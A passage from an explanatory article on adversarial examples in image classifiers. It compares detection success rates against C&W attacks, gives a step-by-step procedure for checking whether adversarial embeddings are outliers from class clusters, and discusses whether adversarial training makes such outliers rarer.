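| Mądry's method | 87% | 44% | 80% | 98% |
| TRADES | 83% | 40% | 82% | 99% |

The comparison with the second row suggests that the extra cluster helps, especially at the larger budget. At the usual budget of about 0.03, however, the method is no better than TRADES. It also did worse in some MNIST tests than the simpler version without the extra cluster. With thresholds that rejected 2% of clean images, C&W succeeded 57% of the time with the extra cluster and 17% without it. A stronger attack might raise any of these success rates.

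### How to check a suspected outlier

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who sees an isolated adversarial example on a map:

1. Choose the layer before looking at the results, and report which one it is. The penultimate layer is the natural choice for questions about class clusters.
2. Compute the class means, the covariance matrix and the set of possible neighbours from clean training images only.
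3. Measure the same distances for clean test images, and use these to set the threshold. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* describes a detector that seemed robust when its threshold came from the images used to fit it, but actually rejected 77% of clean images.
4. Look separately at the clean test images that the network misclassifies. If they are just as far from the clusters, the distance is a sign of a difficult image and not specifically of an attack.
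5. Add random noise with the same ℓ2 length as each perturbation and measure the distances again. Compressed images make another useful control.
6. Redraw the map with several random starting positions and several settings for perplexity or the number of neighbours. Draw the clean embeddings alone as well, to see whether the adversarial ones have distorted the map.
7. Check the full-space distance of every point that looks isolated, and also of those that don't, since the map may have hidden some outliers.

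If a distance threshold flags 1% of clean test images and the attack has no effect on distance, the threshold would also flag about ten out of 1,000 adversarial examples. A count of 14 would be weak evidence that the attack produces unusual embeddings, because chance typically shifts the count by about three, but a count of 200 would be strong evidence. Comparing the flagged examples' distances to the nearest class means would then show how many lie between clusters and how many are far from all of them.

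### Does adversarial training make such outliers rarer?

None of the studies discussed here measures whether adversarial training makes atypical adversarial examples rarer. Joe and colleagues included adversarially trained networks but scored them by class probability, not distance. Ismalej and colleagues measured how far attacks moved embeddings, but that distance doesn't determine whether an embedding ends up inside or outside a cluster.

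Adversarial training might produce fewer outliers because it reduces how far a perturbation can move an embedding. It also leaves test images more loosely clustered, so an embedding has to be further out to count as unusual. But an attack that can't move an embedding into another cluster may leave it between clusters, and Su and colleagues found that perturbed embeddings were more spread out than clean ones even in robust networks.

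The answer could also depend on whether outliers are counted as a share of all attacked images or only of successful attacks. Suppose an attack fools a standard network on all 1,000 test images, and 50 of the embeddings are far from every cluster. Outliers are then 5% by either count. If the attack fools a robust network on only 450 images and produces 45 outliers, all among those 450, outliers fall to 4.5% of attacked images but rise to 10% of successful attacks. A useful experiment would report both shares for standard and adversarially trained networks with the same architecture, under the same attacks, and set each network's distance threshold from its own clean test images.
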